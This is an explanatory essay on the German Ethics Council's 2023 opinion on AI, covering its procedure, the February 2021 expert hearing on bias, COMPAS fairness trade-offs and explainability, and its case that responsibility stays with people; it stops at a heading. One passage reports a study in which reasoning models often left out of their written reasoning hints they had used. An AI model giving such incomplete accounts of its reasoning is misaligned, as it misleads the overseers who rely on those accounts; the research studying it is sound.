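# The hearings and disagreements behind the German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion on AI

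## The request, the hearings and what the record shows

*Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine", 2023) is the German Ethics Council's opinion on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The Council uses "opinion" (Stellungnahme) to mean a long report with recommendations that it adopts as a body. The Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent panel of experts that advises the Bundestag (the federal parliament) and the federal government. Its members spent more than two years asking what happens to people when they hand machines the tasks and decisions that used to be theirs, which the Council calls delegation.

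The Council consulted outside experts, partly in public and partly in private, and its members disagreed on some points. The Council's rules determine how much of this an outsider can reconstruct.

### The Council and its rules on dissent

The Council's legal basis is a federal statute that came into force on 1 August 2007. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2021* (2022) reprints the full text in an annex, along with the rules of procedure the Council adopted in December 2018. The president of the Bundestag appoints the Council's 26 members for four years, half proposed by the Bundestag and half by the government, and can reappoint them once. Members may not sit in a federal or state parliament or government. They come from the natural sciences, medicine, theology, philosophy, law and some other fields, and under the statute they should hold a range of ethical approaches and opinions.

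By law, Council members who disagree with a text during drafting may express their view in it. Under the rules of procedure, when the Council publishes an opinion with diverging votes or recommendations, it prints members' names under the vote each of them chose. Those who abstain stay anonymous. Dissenting members can also demand a Sondervotum, a separate dissenting vote, which the Council must attach to the majority's decision.

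Other rules limit what outsiders can learn. The plenary meets about once a month, normally in public, but a majority can close a session. The working groups, which write the drafts, always meet in private. Minutes record only results, and the Council has to put them online only for public sessions. Members and staff have a legal duty to stay silent about closed deliberations and confidential papers.

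The Council sometimes reports its members' disagreements in detail. Its short recommendation of December 2021 on compulsory vaccination against COVID-19 recorded that 20 members voted for the text and four against. Seven members wanted to extend compulsory vaccination only to adults at particular risk, and 13 wanted to extend it to every adult who could have the vaccine. The opinion on AI gives nothing as exact about its disagreements.

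### The request and the working group

In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, asked the Council for a multidisciplinary opinion on the relationship between humans and machines. Parliament had already set up two commissions of inquiry, one on AI and one on vocational training in a digital working world, and the opinion was meant to give this debate a more fundamental basis. When the Council's chair, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, presented the finished text on 20 March 2023, she also said that Schäuble had made the request in October 2020 (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, 2023).

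Simon (2023), who led the work, gave a different chronology in *KI Im Klassenzimmer*, slides for a webinar on AI in classrooms. On one slide, Simon dated the enquiry from Schäuble and the parliamentary groups to March 2020, the start of the working group to August 2020 and the end of work on the content to November 2022. In its annual report, the Council describes the working group as its response to the October request, but by Simon's dates the group already existed. An informal enquiry in spring followed by a formal letter in autumn would explain the gap, though that is a guess. The Council was also between terms. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2020*, the first plenary session of the new term, which elected Buyx, took place on 28 May, so an enquiry from March may have waited for the new members.

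Bundestag presidents still ask the Council for opinions. In 2026 Julia Klöckner requested its ethical view of a social media ban, and the Council published its answer on 11 June, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2026).

Judith Simon, professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg, led the working group. Her deputy was the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who was also a deputy chair of the Council. In 2021 the group consisted of 15 of the Council's 24 members and the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann, who stayed on as an outside member after his Council term ended that February. The group drafted the text in meetings that nobody else could attend.

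The group began with very broad questions. It asked which differences between people and machines matter ethically, where the two are converging, and how that affects people's understanding of themselves. It also asked what values and visions lie behind the relationship, and what role ideas of intelligence, reason, autonomy and responsibility play in judging partly autonomous systems. In 2021 the group planned to apply its answers to fields including medicine, communication, education and democracy. By 2023 public administration had replaced democracy on the list, and democracy comes up mostly under public communication.

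### Who advised the Council, and how

The Deutscher Ethikrat thanks nine outside experts in the opinion's acknowledgements. Four of them spoke in public, at an online hearing during a plenary session on 25 February 2021. The transcript is titled *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2021).

Ulrike von Luxburg, professor for the theory of machine learning at Tübingen, opened with a talk on what the technology can and cannot do. Her Tübingen colleague Matthias Bethge spoke about where machine learning was heading. Tanja Schultz of the University of Bremen covered how people and machines interact, including speech recognition, and Stefan Remy, who directs a neurobiology institute in Magdeburg, covered AI in brain research. Each had 15 to 20 minutes, followed by questions. The programme set aside 90 minutes at the end for a joint discussion chaired by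 Simon. Only Council members could question the speakers. The public watched a livestream, this time without the online chat.

All four are scientists, and the Council had invited them for their technical knowledge. Buyx said in her welcome that the Council needed a good grasp of the technology and the state of research to think about the ethics. The speakers gave examples from medicine, banking and job centres, but nobody on the programme represented a school, a hospital or a benefits office.

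Inge Molenaar, an education researcher, and Ute Schmid, a computer scientist, spoke at a second, closed hearing and gave written advice on the use of AI in schools. The acknowledgements give no date for the hearing, and the annual report for 2021 does not list it among the year's events. The Council writes that Molenaar and Schmid "supplemented" the first hearing, which suggests that theirs came later.

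Matthias May gave the Council "helpful insights" into algorithmic systems in medical diagnostics, though it is unclear whether he did so in a meeting or in writing. Schmid and two law professors, Wolfgang Schulz and Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, contributed their expertise to passages on law and computing. Schmid also took part in a closed hearing and made a written submission, and was therefore the most heavily used adviser on the list. No one is listed as an adviser on social work or policing, although the chapter on public administration deals with both. The law professors may have covered some of this material.

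The acknowledgements therefore list one public hearing and one closed one. The annual report for 2021 describes only two public expert hearings that year, one on AI and one in May on pandemics, and the Council also counts two in the introduction. Another passage in the report gives the number as three, which looks like a slip.

### What the record leaves open

The transcript of the public hearing runs to nearly 60 pages, more than 20 of which are discussion. The Council edited it for readability and made additions and corrections in places, so it is not verbatim. The speakers' exact words are in the full video, which the Council put on its website.

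The closed hearing appears to have left no such record. The Council may publish the results of closed deliberations but is not required to. Its duty of confidentiality applies to members and staff, and the statute does not mention invited experts, so Molenaar and Schmid could presumably describe their own advice. Readers can see what the Council concluded about schools but cannot check how far the two experts agreed with it or with each other.

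Disagreements among members are harder still to trace. The opinion has 39 recommendations on its four fields, and two of them record a split:

- In recommendation 11 on education, members divide over whether schools might one day use technology that monitors pupils' attention and emotions.
- In recommendation 7 on communication, some members want to extend media-law duties of plurality, neutrality and objectivity to the news functions of social media, where these resemble traditional media.

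In both places the Deutscher Ethikrat writes only of a "part" of the Council or its members, without names or numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether the Council was evenly divided or only two or three members disagreed. The Council sets out both positions on education with reasons, but on communication it mentions only the members who want the extension, in one sentence, and does not say whether the others opposed it, doubted that it would work or had no settled view.

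This does not fit easily with the rule about printing names. Perhaps the Council thought the rule did not apply because both cases involved differences within a recommendation that everyone could otherwise support. The procedure for adopting opinions is set out in an annex to the rules of procedure, which the annual report does not include. The opinion's table of contents has no entry for a Sondervotum.

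The other 37 recommendations carry no note of dissent, but they were not necessarily unanimous, because members can choose whether to record a dissent. During two years of closed meetings, members presumably gave way on some sentences to win others, and the final text shows none of that bargaining. The record consists of a well-documented exchange with four scientists and a list of agreed positions, with two visible disagreements.

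### Three parts and four fields

The opinion has three parts. Part I covers the technology and the philosophy. It introduces the Council's central concept, authorship (Autorschaft), meaning that a person is the originator of their own actions and life. To judge a use of AI, the Council asks whether it widens people's scope for action (expansion), narrows it (diminishment) or takes a person's place (replacement). The same system can affect people differently. Software that helps an official work through cases faster may leave the applicant with fewer options, so the Council keeps asking *whose* authorship grows or shrinks.

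Part II applies this test to medicine, school education, public communication and public administration. The examples include software that looks for tumours in medical images, tutoring programs, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and risk estimates in welfare and police work. The Council picked these fields because AI had spread through them to very different degrees and replaced different amounts of human work. In all four, one side tends to hold much more power than the other, as a doctor does over a patient or an authority over someone who needs its help.

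Part III covers ten themes that run through all the fields, including discrimination, privacy and deskilling (the loss of professional skill because a machine now does the task). Each theme ends with a recommendation. Page numbers differ between versions of the opinion. Simon gives the length as 287 pages and cites a passage on education from page 164, but the education chapter begins on page 219 in the typeset edition.

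### Machine learning and decision support

Most of the systems in the opinion rely on machine learning, which von Luxburg explained at the public hearing with the example of skin cancer. First, somebody defines the task, which here is to tell from a picture whether a patch of skin is cancerous. The training data are pictures that a doctor has already sorted into healthy and cancerous. A learning algorithm then searches a large set of mathematical functions, each of which turns a picture into a yes or a no, and selects one whose answers match the doctor's labels well. The hope is that this function will also give the right answer for new, unlabelled pictures. In the Deutscher Ethikrat's transcript, von Luxburg describes what such an algorithm contains as essentially mathematical optimisation and statistics.

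Developers don't have to specify what a tumour is or why it grows. They only need a function that performs well, whereas a weather forecast starts from a physical model of winds and temperatures. The drawback is that even trained staff who can read the code usually cannot fully trace how the system reaches its results, which is why it is usually called a black box.

In supervised learning, an algorithm learns from labelled examples. In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, it gets feedback after each step on whether that step brought it closer to a goal. Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, and it works especially well with large amounts of data.

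All of these methods make errors, and reducing one kind of error can increase another. Adjusting the skin cancer system to miss fewer tumours, for example, will usually make it raise more false alarms. Which error is more acceptable depends on what the system is for, and the Deutscher Ethikrat treats that choice as an ethical question as well as a technical one.

Decision support software gives a score or a recommendation, but a person formally decides. A doctor sees a suspicious area marked on a scan, or a probation officer sees an estimate of how dangerous an offender is, and each can overrule the software. But people often trust a machine's result more readily than a person's and stop checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. The Council warns that software meant only to advise can in this way become the actual decision-maker.

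This kind of software was the Council's main concern. In a brochure for an event in June 2024, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2024) described the opinion as focusing primarily on decision support. The timing helps explain this focus. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, the same month in which, by Simon's dates, the working group finished the content. The opinion mentions ChatGPT as an example of a system whose texts often no longer look machine-made, but the group had mostly considered systems that sort, score and recommend.

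## What the experts told the Council in February 2021

Council members returned to Ulrike von Luxburg's opening talk throughout the public hearing. According to the Council's transcript, she said that she was enthusiastic about machine learning but that people made "fantasy demands" of it. She said engineers cannot, in principle, meet some ethically desirable demands, so five more years of research would not help. She spoke 21 months before ChatGPT was released, and much of what the speakers said about the technology is now out of date, but their disagreements about delegation mostly didn't depend on the state of the technology.

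### Bias in the data

Companies often train a system on data collected for another purpose, such as photos from the internet, and the system picks up whatever patterns the data contain. Von Luxburg's example was a program that completes analogies after training on texts by journalists. Given France and Paris, it pairs Germany with Berlin. Given "man" and "surgeon", it pairs "woman" with "nurse", and given "man" and "programmer", it pairs "woman" with "housewife". The slides for the talk, *Ethik und KI* (von Luxburg 2021), also describe an Amazon program for sorting job applications that preferred men because most of the employees who had counted as successful were men.

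A newspaper report about an employment office bothered von Luxburg more. The office was considering sorting unemployed people into those who were easy to place and those who were hard to place, so that staff could target their help. Past records show women in part-time work and migrants in low-skilled jobs, and a system trained on those records would reproduce that pattern. Developers can sometimes correct part of a bias, she said, but no technique prevents it automatically, and a neutral AI will never exist.

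None of the other speakers contradicted this. Tanja Schultz added that bias also comes from the developers, most of whom then worked in Silicon Valley and increasingly in China, and from the interests of whoever pays them. Matthias Bethge agreed that many problems have no full solution but thought engineers could still improve things a good deal. To protect privacy, for example, they can send a learning algorithm to the machines that hold the data, so that nobody has to collect the data in one place.

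### What counts as a fair score

Similarly, a bank's old records may lead a lending program to rate people from minorities as worse borrowers. Developers who want to correct this have to define fairness for the program, and von Luxburg said that several sensible definitions are provably incompatible. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant in the United States is to reoffend.

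The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as more than low risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with a high score went on to reoffend about equally often. Von Luxburg explained that, by the company's test, a score of 8 means the same for a black defendant as for a white one. She said that this looks perfectly fair until one asks, as ProPublica did, how COMPAS had rated the people who did not reoffend.

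Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. A score flags some defendants as high-risk in each of two groups of 100. In both groups, 60% of those flagged reoffend, and so do 20% of the rest.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 75 | 25 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
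| All reoffenders | 50 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who do not reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Missed, among those who reoffend | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A flag means a 60% risk of reoffending in either group, so a judge can read the score the same way for everyone. But defendants who would never reoffend have a 60% chance of being wrongly flagged if they are in group A and a 14% chance if they are in group B. The score also misses half of the reoffenders in group B but only a tenth of those in group A.

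A better algorithm would not remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the figures depend on one another:

false-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The false-flag rate is 1 × 2/3 × 0.9, or 60%, for group A and 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.5, or about 14%, for group B. If v is the same for both groups but p differs, the groups cannot have both the same false-flag rate and the same miss rate unless the score never flags anyone wrongly.

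Suppose the developers tune the score until group A has the same error rates as group B. The score flags 25 of A's 50 reoffenders and about 7 of the 50 people in A who don't reoffend. Of the people flagged, 78% reoffend in group A and 60% in group B, so the judge can no longer read a flag the same way for both groups.

Chouldechova found this conflict in ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. In that data, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, and the error rates differed between the groups at every cutoff for "high risk". Those percentages are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset and corrected the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. But the mistake had little effect on the false-flag and miss rates, and the proof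 only requires that the two groups reoffend at different rates.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. They required each score to match the actual reoffending rate in both groups, so that 30% of the people who score 30% reoffend, whichever group they are in. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend to have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal reoffending rates. The proof applies whether an algorithm or a group of officials produces the score.

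Von Luxburg also said that developers get the highest accuracy when they train a program for accuracy alone. Adding a fairness requirement lowers accuracy, so somebody has to decide how much of it to give up.

But how much the lost accuracy matters depends on what the program predicts. COMPAS is judged against records of new arrests, which are only a stand-in for new crimes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the lost accuracy is accuracy at predicting whom the police will arrest rather than who will commit a crime. Von Luxburg made a related point later in the hearing, saying that Facebook cannot measure whether its users are satisfied, so it measures how long they stay on the site.

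Two members of the working group thought von Luxburg was holding machines to a higher standard than people. Franz-Josef Bormann pointed out that philosophers don't agree on justice either, and asked why a machine should be expected to settle it. Von Luxburg accepted the comparison but said that philosophers can leave the question open, whereas a developer has to pick a definition before the program can run. She didn't want engineers to make that choice and said others were better suited to it.

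Carl Friedrich Gethmann found von Luxburg too pessimistic. He said that it is hopeless to ask what fairness is in general, but that people can agree on it case by case. Hardly anyone objects if a bank looks at an applicant's finances and repayment record. For university places, nobody would accept an applicant's wealth as a criterion, and a lottery might be fairer. Von Luxburg agreed that some cases are fairly clear, but said that in many others people dispute the definition of fairness itself, as with COMPAS.

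Gethmann's examples are mostly about which facts about a person may count. COMPAS raises a different problem, because two reasonable definitions of fairness conflict even within a single context, with one purpose and one kind of decision. Case-by-case agreement would help with some of the systems the Council was looking at, but for risk scores, somebody would still have to choose whose errors matter more.

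### Explanations and the oracle

People want explanations from machines for different reasons. Von Luxburg mentioned a doctor who wants to know why a program detected skin cancer, a customer whose bank has refused a loan, and a court that has to find out why a self-driving car hit a tree. Researchers had developed many methods for producing explanations, and some worked well in medicine. But an explanation simplifies what the system does, and every simplification introduces its own bias.

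Companies can also manipulate explanations. If the law forces a firm to explain whether its hiring software considered an applicant's sex, the firm can give an explanation that sounds excellent but doesn't match what the software does. Von Luxburg said this had been possible, in subtle ways, with every explanation method so far. She concluded that explanations can support a decision but would not stand up in court.

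AI systems have since begun to explain themselves in fluent prose, which nobody at the hearing discussed. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far one can trust these explanations. They put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but the result fits von Luxburg's warning, even though no company had set out to deceive anyone here.

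Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology attending his first session as a member, worried that algorithms would become so complex that nobody could reconstruct how a result followed from the data. People could then only believe the machine or not, like the ancient Greeks before the oracle at Delphi, and he thought this a bad state for an enlightened society. Bormann asked whether to distinguish opacity that engineers can address from opacity that is unavoidable.

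Von Luxburg didn't address Bormann's distinction directly, but her answer implied that much of the opacity will remain. She said that making the algorithm itself transparent will not work, but that the procedure it has to pass before anyone may use it can be transparent. Passengers don't need to know how an aircraft engine works if they can rely on a competent body having tested it. Machine learning had no comparable procedure in 2021. Any company could deploy an algorithm, and no rules specified how to test it, on which data or in which situations.

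This is probably her most useful proposal, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers understand an aircraft's engine even if passengers don't, while many learning systems are black boxes even to their developers. Testing also shows how often a system is right in general, but a defendant or a loan applicant wants to know whether it is right in their case, which is closer to Grunwald's concern. And a test for fairness needs a pass mark, so someone must still choose between definitions of fairness.

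Schultz wanted more than tested procedures and asked the Council to insist that AI systems always make clear why they decide as they do. In her abstract in the Council's conference folder, she also called for publicly funded research to make algorithms transparent and explainable as open source. Von Luxburg had said shortly before that a system "can't explain" and never really will. The two never debated this disagreement in full. Open source would help with von Luxburg's procedure by letting outsiders see the code and repeat the tests, but it would not meet Schultz's demand for the reasons behind a decision.

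Von Luxburg was a little less categorical by the end. Stephan Kruip, a physicist and patent examiner, recalled that in 2000 people had expected software to replace examiners. He said the search results had become impressive, but a person who produced them would be thought not to have understood the invention. He asked whether AI could understand anything at all. Von Luxburg answered that understanding would require explanations and models of the world, which most algorithms did not build, but that this might change. Bethge thought AI could understand things in principle.

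The neurobiologist Stefan Remy was talking about brains, but his argument implies that how much opacity people can accept depends on what they do with the result. He conceded that machine learning can read information out of the brain without anyone understanding how the brain works, as Schultz's research on turning brain signals into speech had shown. But he argued that writing into the brain requires a model of the mechanism. Every stimulation changes the connections between nerve cells, and without such a model nobody can predict the effect, which might include a lasting change of personality. When the biologist Ursula Klingmüller pressed him, he ruled out simply trying things and seeing how the brain reacts.

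### The judge and the score

Judith Simon asked von Luxburg whether she would oppose machine learning altogether in any area. Von Luxburg named prison decisions. She said that a judge meets the person and can take in things that an algorithm cannot, and that she would find it hard to accept her daughter going to jail because of an algorithm. She also wanted no AI where errors are unacceptable, as with autonomous weapons, or where they would do disproportionate harm. She considered credit a grey area because banks had used scores for 50 years without catastrophe.

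Von Luxburg was "very pessimistic" about the usual defence of such systems, that the software only suggests a score and the judge decides. She imagined a judge just before lunch who reads that the system predicts this person will commit a crime, agrees, and is done. The opinion later discusses this danger as automation bias. Von Luxburg cited no study at the hearing, and nobody asked for one. It is an empirical question how often judges follow a score against their own judgement and how often they ignore it.

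Bethge opened his talk by mildly disagreeing. He said that people make many errors and that engineers often build things to prevent them. He later extended this point to fairness, saying that if nobody can satisfy every definition of it, that is as true of people as of machines. Kleinberg and colleagues had also said that their proof applied to both. But Bethge still wanted engineers to proceed calmly and carefully, because the new systems they put into the world affect how people live.

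Von Luxburg had made part of his argument herself. Answering Grunwald, she had said that human decisions aren't transparent either, that a judge may be hungry or in a bad mood, and that one always has to ask what the machine is being compared with. She didn't know whether courts should do without AI and live with the judge's unfairness, or measure both and compare them. Even a comparison requires people to agree first on a definition of fairness.

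In the afternoon discussion, Steffen Augsberg, another Council member, suggested why the two speakers had reacted so differently. He said people have long learned to accept human weaknesses but are not yet familiar with those of algorithms, so a machine may just replace one set of weaknesses with another. Bethge's own slides had shown how strange the new weaknesses can be. A change to a photo that no person would notice could make a program label it an ostrich, and a system that associated cows with grass could misidentify a cow on a beach. An appeal court, which knows roughly what mistakes a tired or prejudiced judge makes, may not recognise mistakes like these.

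In their replies to Augsberg, the two came much closer to agreeing. Bethge said that judges in particular must try to consider every aspect of a case, and that machines were far from being able to do so. AI was for now a tool, he said, but he thought machines could in the long run learn to choose better courses of action. Von Luxburg conceded that people could trust such systems more as they learned to understand and control them. She would want to know whether a private firm or a public body had built the system, which data it was built on, and exactly how the judge would work with it. A public body would have its own difficulty, since it could hardly publish the records of all past prisoners. The two still disagreed, mostly about the future and about how much risk to take, which von Luxburg called partly a personal question.

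### Who decides where machines are used

Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl put Simon's question to Bethge and Schultz as well. Bethge had no simple rules but said he discusses likely uses with his doctoral students. One student had given up a project on finding objects in images because the dataset contained many military objects. Bethge still wanted to know how visual search works and concluded that researchers should pick a problem with a clear benefit, such as finding missing people.

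Schultz feared the question did not arise, because nobody could prevent companies from using AI as they liked. She said schools in China were already measuring pupils' brain activity to see how distracted they were. Germany could not forbid that, she said, but democratic governments and universities could insist on open research, fundamental rights and people's control over their own data.

Von Luxburg thought the law could do more to settle whether any company may use face recognition to track where people go, whether a state body may do so and on what conditions, and whether an employment office may just try out a system for classifying the unemployed. She couldn't say what the rules should look like in detail, but she met unease about AI in almost every conversation, even with her neighbour, and feared that people would eventually reject the useful applications too. Grunwald recalled the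 public dialogues on nanotechnology around 2003, which had won a good deal of trust. Von Luxburg's group in Tübingen was holding similar events, but companies mostly kept quiet at them.

The Council also heard about machines that restore lost abilities. Schultz's group had built a system that turns a person's imagined speech into audible speech almost without delay. She hoped it would help patients who can no longer move or speak. Another project used interviews recorded with more than a thousand people over 20 years and found changes in speech ten years before the onset of dementia. Schultz imagined a voluntary telephone service that would check callers' speech. The gerontologist Andreas Kruse, a Council member who had worked with her, asked that the opinion give such uses real weight. Remy was warier of the companies involved and suspected that some used illness as a pretext for selling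 enhancements to healthy people.

The scientists were least comfortable with the question of responsibility. When Schlögl-Flierl asked all four who is responsible for what, they answered as researchers, discussing dual use and how hard it is to foresee where basic research will lead. She then pointed out that none of them had considered whether AI itself could be responsible. Von Luxburg objected strongly to the idea, saying that an AI is not a person and that whoever trains it is responsible for choosing sensible data and tests. She said a computer scientist was not qualified to decide whether the developer, the researcher or the company should answer for a self-driving car's accident.

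## Why responsibility stays with people, and what follows for public authorities

Ulrike von Luxburg had told the hearing that an AI cannot be responsible because it is not a person. In its opinion, the Council reached the same conclusion on philosophical grounds. It argued roughly that only someone who can act can be responsible, and that acting means changing the world on purpose and under one's own control, which requires intentions. In the Council's view, machines have no intentions, so they cannot act or be responsible, and responsibility stays with the people who develop, commission and use them.

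If responsibility stays with people, an office that wrongly refuses someone benefits cannot blame its software. Julian Nida-Rümelin went further at the press conference, saying that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them.

### Action and intention

Hardly anyone disputes that responsibility requires action, if "action" is defined broadly enough. The Council counts deliberate omissions as actions, and it holds people responsible for results they did not intend but could have foreseen. A programmer whose mistake later injures someone on the road is responsible if the programmer could have foreseen and avoided the harm.

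Whether action requires intention depends partly on how "action" is defined. The Council finds it sensible to reserve the word for humans, so that the concept of an actor isn't applied too broadly. The sociologist Werner Rammert instead distinguishes three levels of action: causing a change, being able to do otherwise, and interpreting and steering one's own behaviour. Software that rejects job applications before the personnel department sees them reaches the first two. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that a system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptive can even be a moral agent.

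The Council admits that its own theory can conflict with theories in which machines can act in some weaker sense. But Rammert and Floridi also think that responsibility requires intention, so responsibility would stay with people even if machines could act in that sense. This conclusion depends much more on whether machines can have intentions than on whether they can act.

### Can a machine have intentions?

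Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature cry out and avoid whatever injured it. It doesn't matter what the state is made of, so a brain and a computer could both have it. On this view, a program has an intention if one of its states does what intentions do in people, such as keeping a goal fixed and adjusting the steps towards it.

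The Council's first reply comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He argued that there is something it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by echo, and that no description of what the bat's mental states do would tell a human what that is. He accepted that mental states can be described by their function and denied only that such a description is complete. His argument is a good objection to the idea that a computer feels pain, but it is less clear that intentions need feelings. Someone can intend to catch the 8:15 train without feeling anything in particular about it.

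The Council then turns to John Searle's Chinese Room. In the Council's version, a person in a closed room receives numbered questions in Chinese through a slot, looks up each number in a table and passes out the prepared answer. Readers outside may think the person knows Chinese. According to the Council, only whoever matched the answers to the questions knows Chinese, not the person in the room or the room as a whole. Software likewise processes signs without understanding what they mean.

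Searle's own version is harder to dismiss, because the person follows rules for combining symbols rather than looking up ready-made answers. It is also closer to today's language models, whose answers nobody wrote out in advance. Functionalists reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the rules and still not understand a word. The Council simply asserts that the room as a whole doesn't understand, which is the point in dispute.

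The Council's last reply is that human reason is embodied. Following Maurice Merleau-Ponty, it distinguishes the physical body that people have from the living, feeling body that they are. People perceive, remember and relate to others through this living body, and they cannot put much of what they know into rules. The Council infers that AI's development has limits.

This seems plausible as an account of people, but less plausible as a limit on machines. The point about rules applies best to older programs, whose developers tried to write down what experts know. Machine learning spread partly because it spares developers that work. The Council itself expects software to increasingly simulate human abilities and often surpass them.

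The Council makes a better argument elsewhere in the same chapter, though it doesn't use that argument against functionalism. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Strawson, it says that people forgive someone who seems to have understood the wrong they did, and resent only those they consider free and accountable. If responsibility is part of this practice of forgiving and resenting, a machine that pursued goals but could neither understand nor regret a wrong would still be a poor candidate for responsibility.

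### A flat no and a footnote

The opinion defines strong AI as AI that has mental states, insight and emotions, which goes beyond even a perfect simulation of human thought. At the press conference, Alena Buyx asked whether machine intelligence could equal human intelligence and whether future machines could act intentionally in the full sense. Her short answer was no. According to the German Ethics Council's text of the statements, Nida-Rümelin then quoted Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that whatever phenomenon one saw, it could never be the intention.

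The German Ethics Council's official English summary, *Humans and Machines* (2023), is more cautious. It says there is "fierce debate" about whether machines will be able to simulate the abilities that make up practical reason, and that it is "questionable" whether they could ever have a coherent practice guided by reasons. The Council rules out treating machines as persons only for the present and the foreseeable future.

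A footnote in Part III of the full text helps explain the difference. A majority of members consider the gap between humans and machines categorical, so that no technical progress can close it, and Buyx's no reflects this view. A minority affirm the gap only for the present and the near future. This is a third visible disagreement, besides the two in the recommendations, and again the Council does not say which members held each view, or how many.

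The two positions diverge as machines improve. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). A functionalist could count this as some evidence of intention, because completing a long proof requires something that does much of what an intention does in a mathematician. Anyone who agrees with Wittgenstein will say it is no evidence of intention at all. The premise is then secure against future results, but a machine's performance can't be used to test it.

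The proof is a bigger problem for another of the Council's claims, that software has no theoretical reason. The Council describes theoretical reason as aiming at true judgements, including those that do not depend on experience, and a computer-checked proof establishes such a judgement. The Council could reply that Claude doesn't understand what it proved, but then it would be relying on the Chinese Room argument again. The proof's success doesn't make Claude responsible for it, because Alpöge released it and would have had to answer for a mistake.

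### When nobody could have known

Even if no machine can be responsible, it doesn't follow that some person is. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made this objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are responsible for a machine, he argued, only if they can adequately predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator may be able to do this. It would then be unfair to blame them, and nobody can blame the machine. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

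The Council answers that operators choose to use the system and are responsible for that choice. This answer holds when they can foresee the kind of harm, even if not the particular case. An authority that knows its software wrongly rejects some applicants cannot claim to be surprised when it happens. The answer is weaker for harm that nobody had any reason to expect. A law can still make someone pay for such harm even if they are not to blame for it.

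The Council also wants rules to prevent a "vacuum" of responsibility and liability, and warns that responsibility could become so diffuse that nobody answers for a wrong decision. Such rules would be unnecessary if responsibility stayed with people automatically, so the claim that it stays with them is partly a demand that lawmakers and authorities name someone in advance. The Council says they have to settle who is responsible, for what, towards whom, before which authority and under which norm. It doesn't say how to divide responsibility among a developer, an authority and an official who all contributed to the same mistake.

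Companies raise a different difficulty because the law lets them sign contracts and makes them pay damages, although they have no living bodies and feel nothing. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar legal status, "electronic person", for the most advanced robots. The Ethics Council limits moral responsibility to natural persons and treats an institution's responsibility as belonging to the people within it. That answers the moral question, but a legislature could still make a machine legally liable. A better objection to doing so is that a machine has only the money someone gives it, so its owner could use it to limit their own liability.

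### Who gains and who loses

The argument about responsibility can't determine which tasks people may hand over, since someone can be responsible for a sensible delegation as well as a reckless one. The Council's test of expansion, diminishment and replacement is meant to help with that decision. Replacement describes how much of a task the machine takes over, up to the whole task, while expansion and diminishment describe the effect on people's scope for action. That scope may grow even when a machine takes over a task completely, and may shrink even when it only gives advice.

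People's options often narrow without anyone intending it. People come to depend on a system, adapt to its requirements or lose older options, for instance when a service assumes that everyone owns a smartphone. The gains and losses often fall to different people, as when a system helps an official work faster but leaves an applicant with fewer options.

At the press conference, Buyx turned the test into a rule: AI must expand people's scope for action and must not diminish it or replace people. The full text is less strict. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat, nobody can settle in general how much delegation is right, and losing some scope can be an advantage, for instance if software reduces wrong diagnoses. The test requires an authority to consider everyone affected, but it provides no way to weigh an official's gain against an applicant's loss.

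Armin Grunwald, who helped write the opinion, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) that people must "continue to have the last word". He also said there that even delegating decisions completely can serve human autonomy. These statements are consistent if having the last word can mean deciding whether and how to use a system, not only deciding each case. But where a person's fate is at stake, Grunwald wanted experts to keep control and individual circumstances to be considered.

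### How advice turns into a decision

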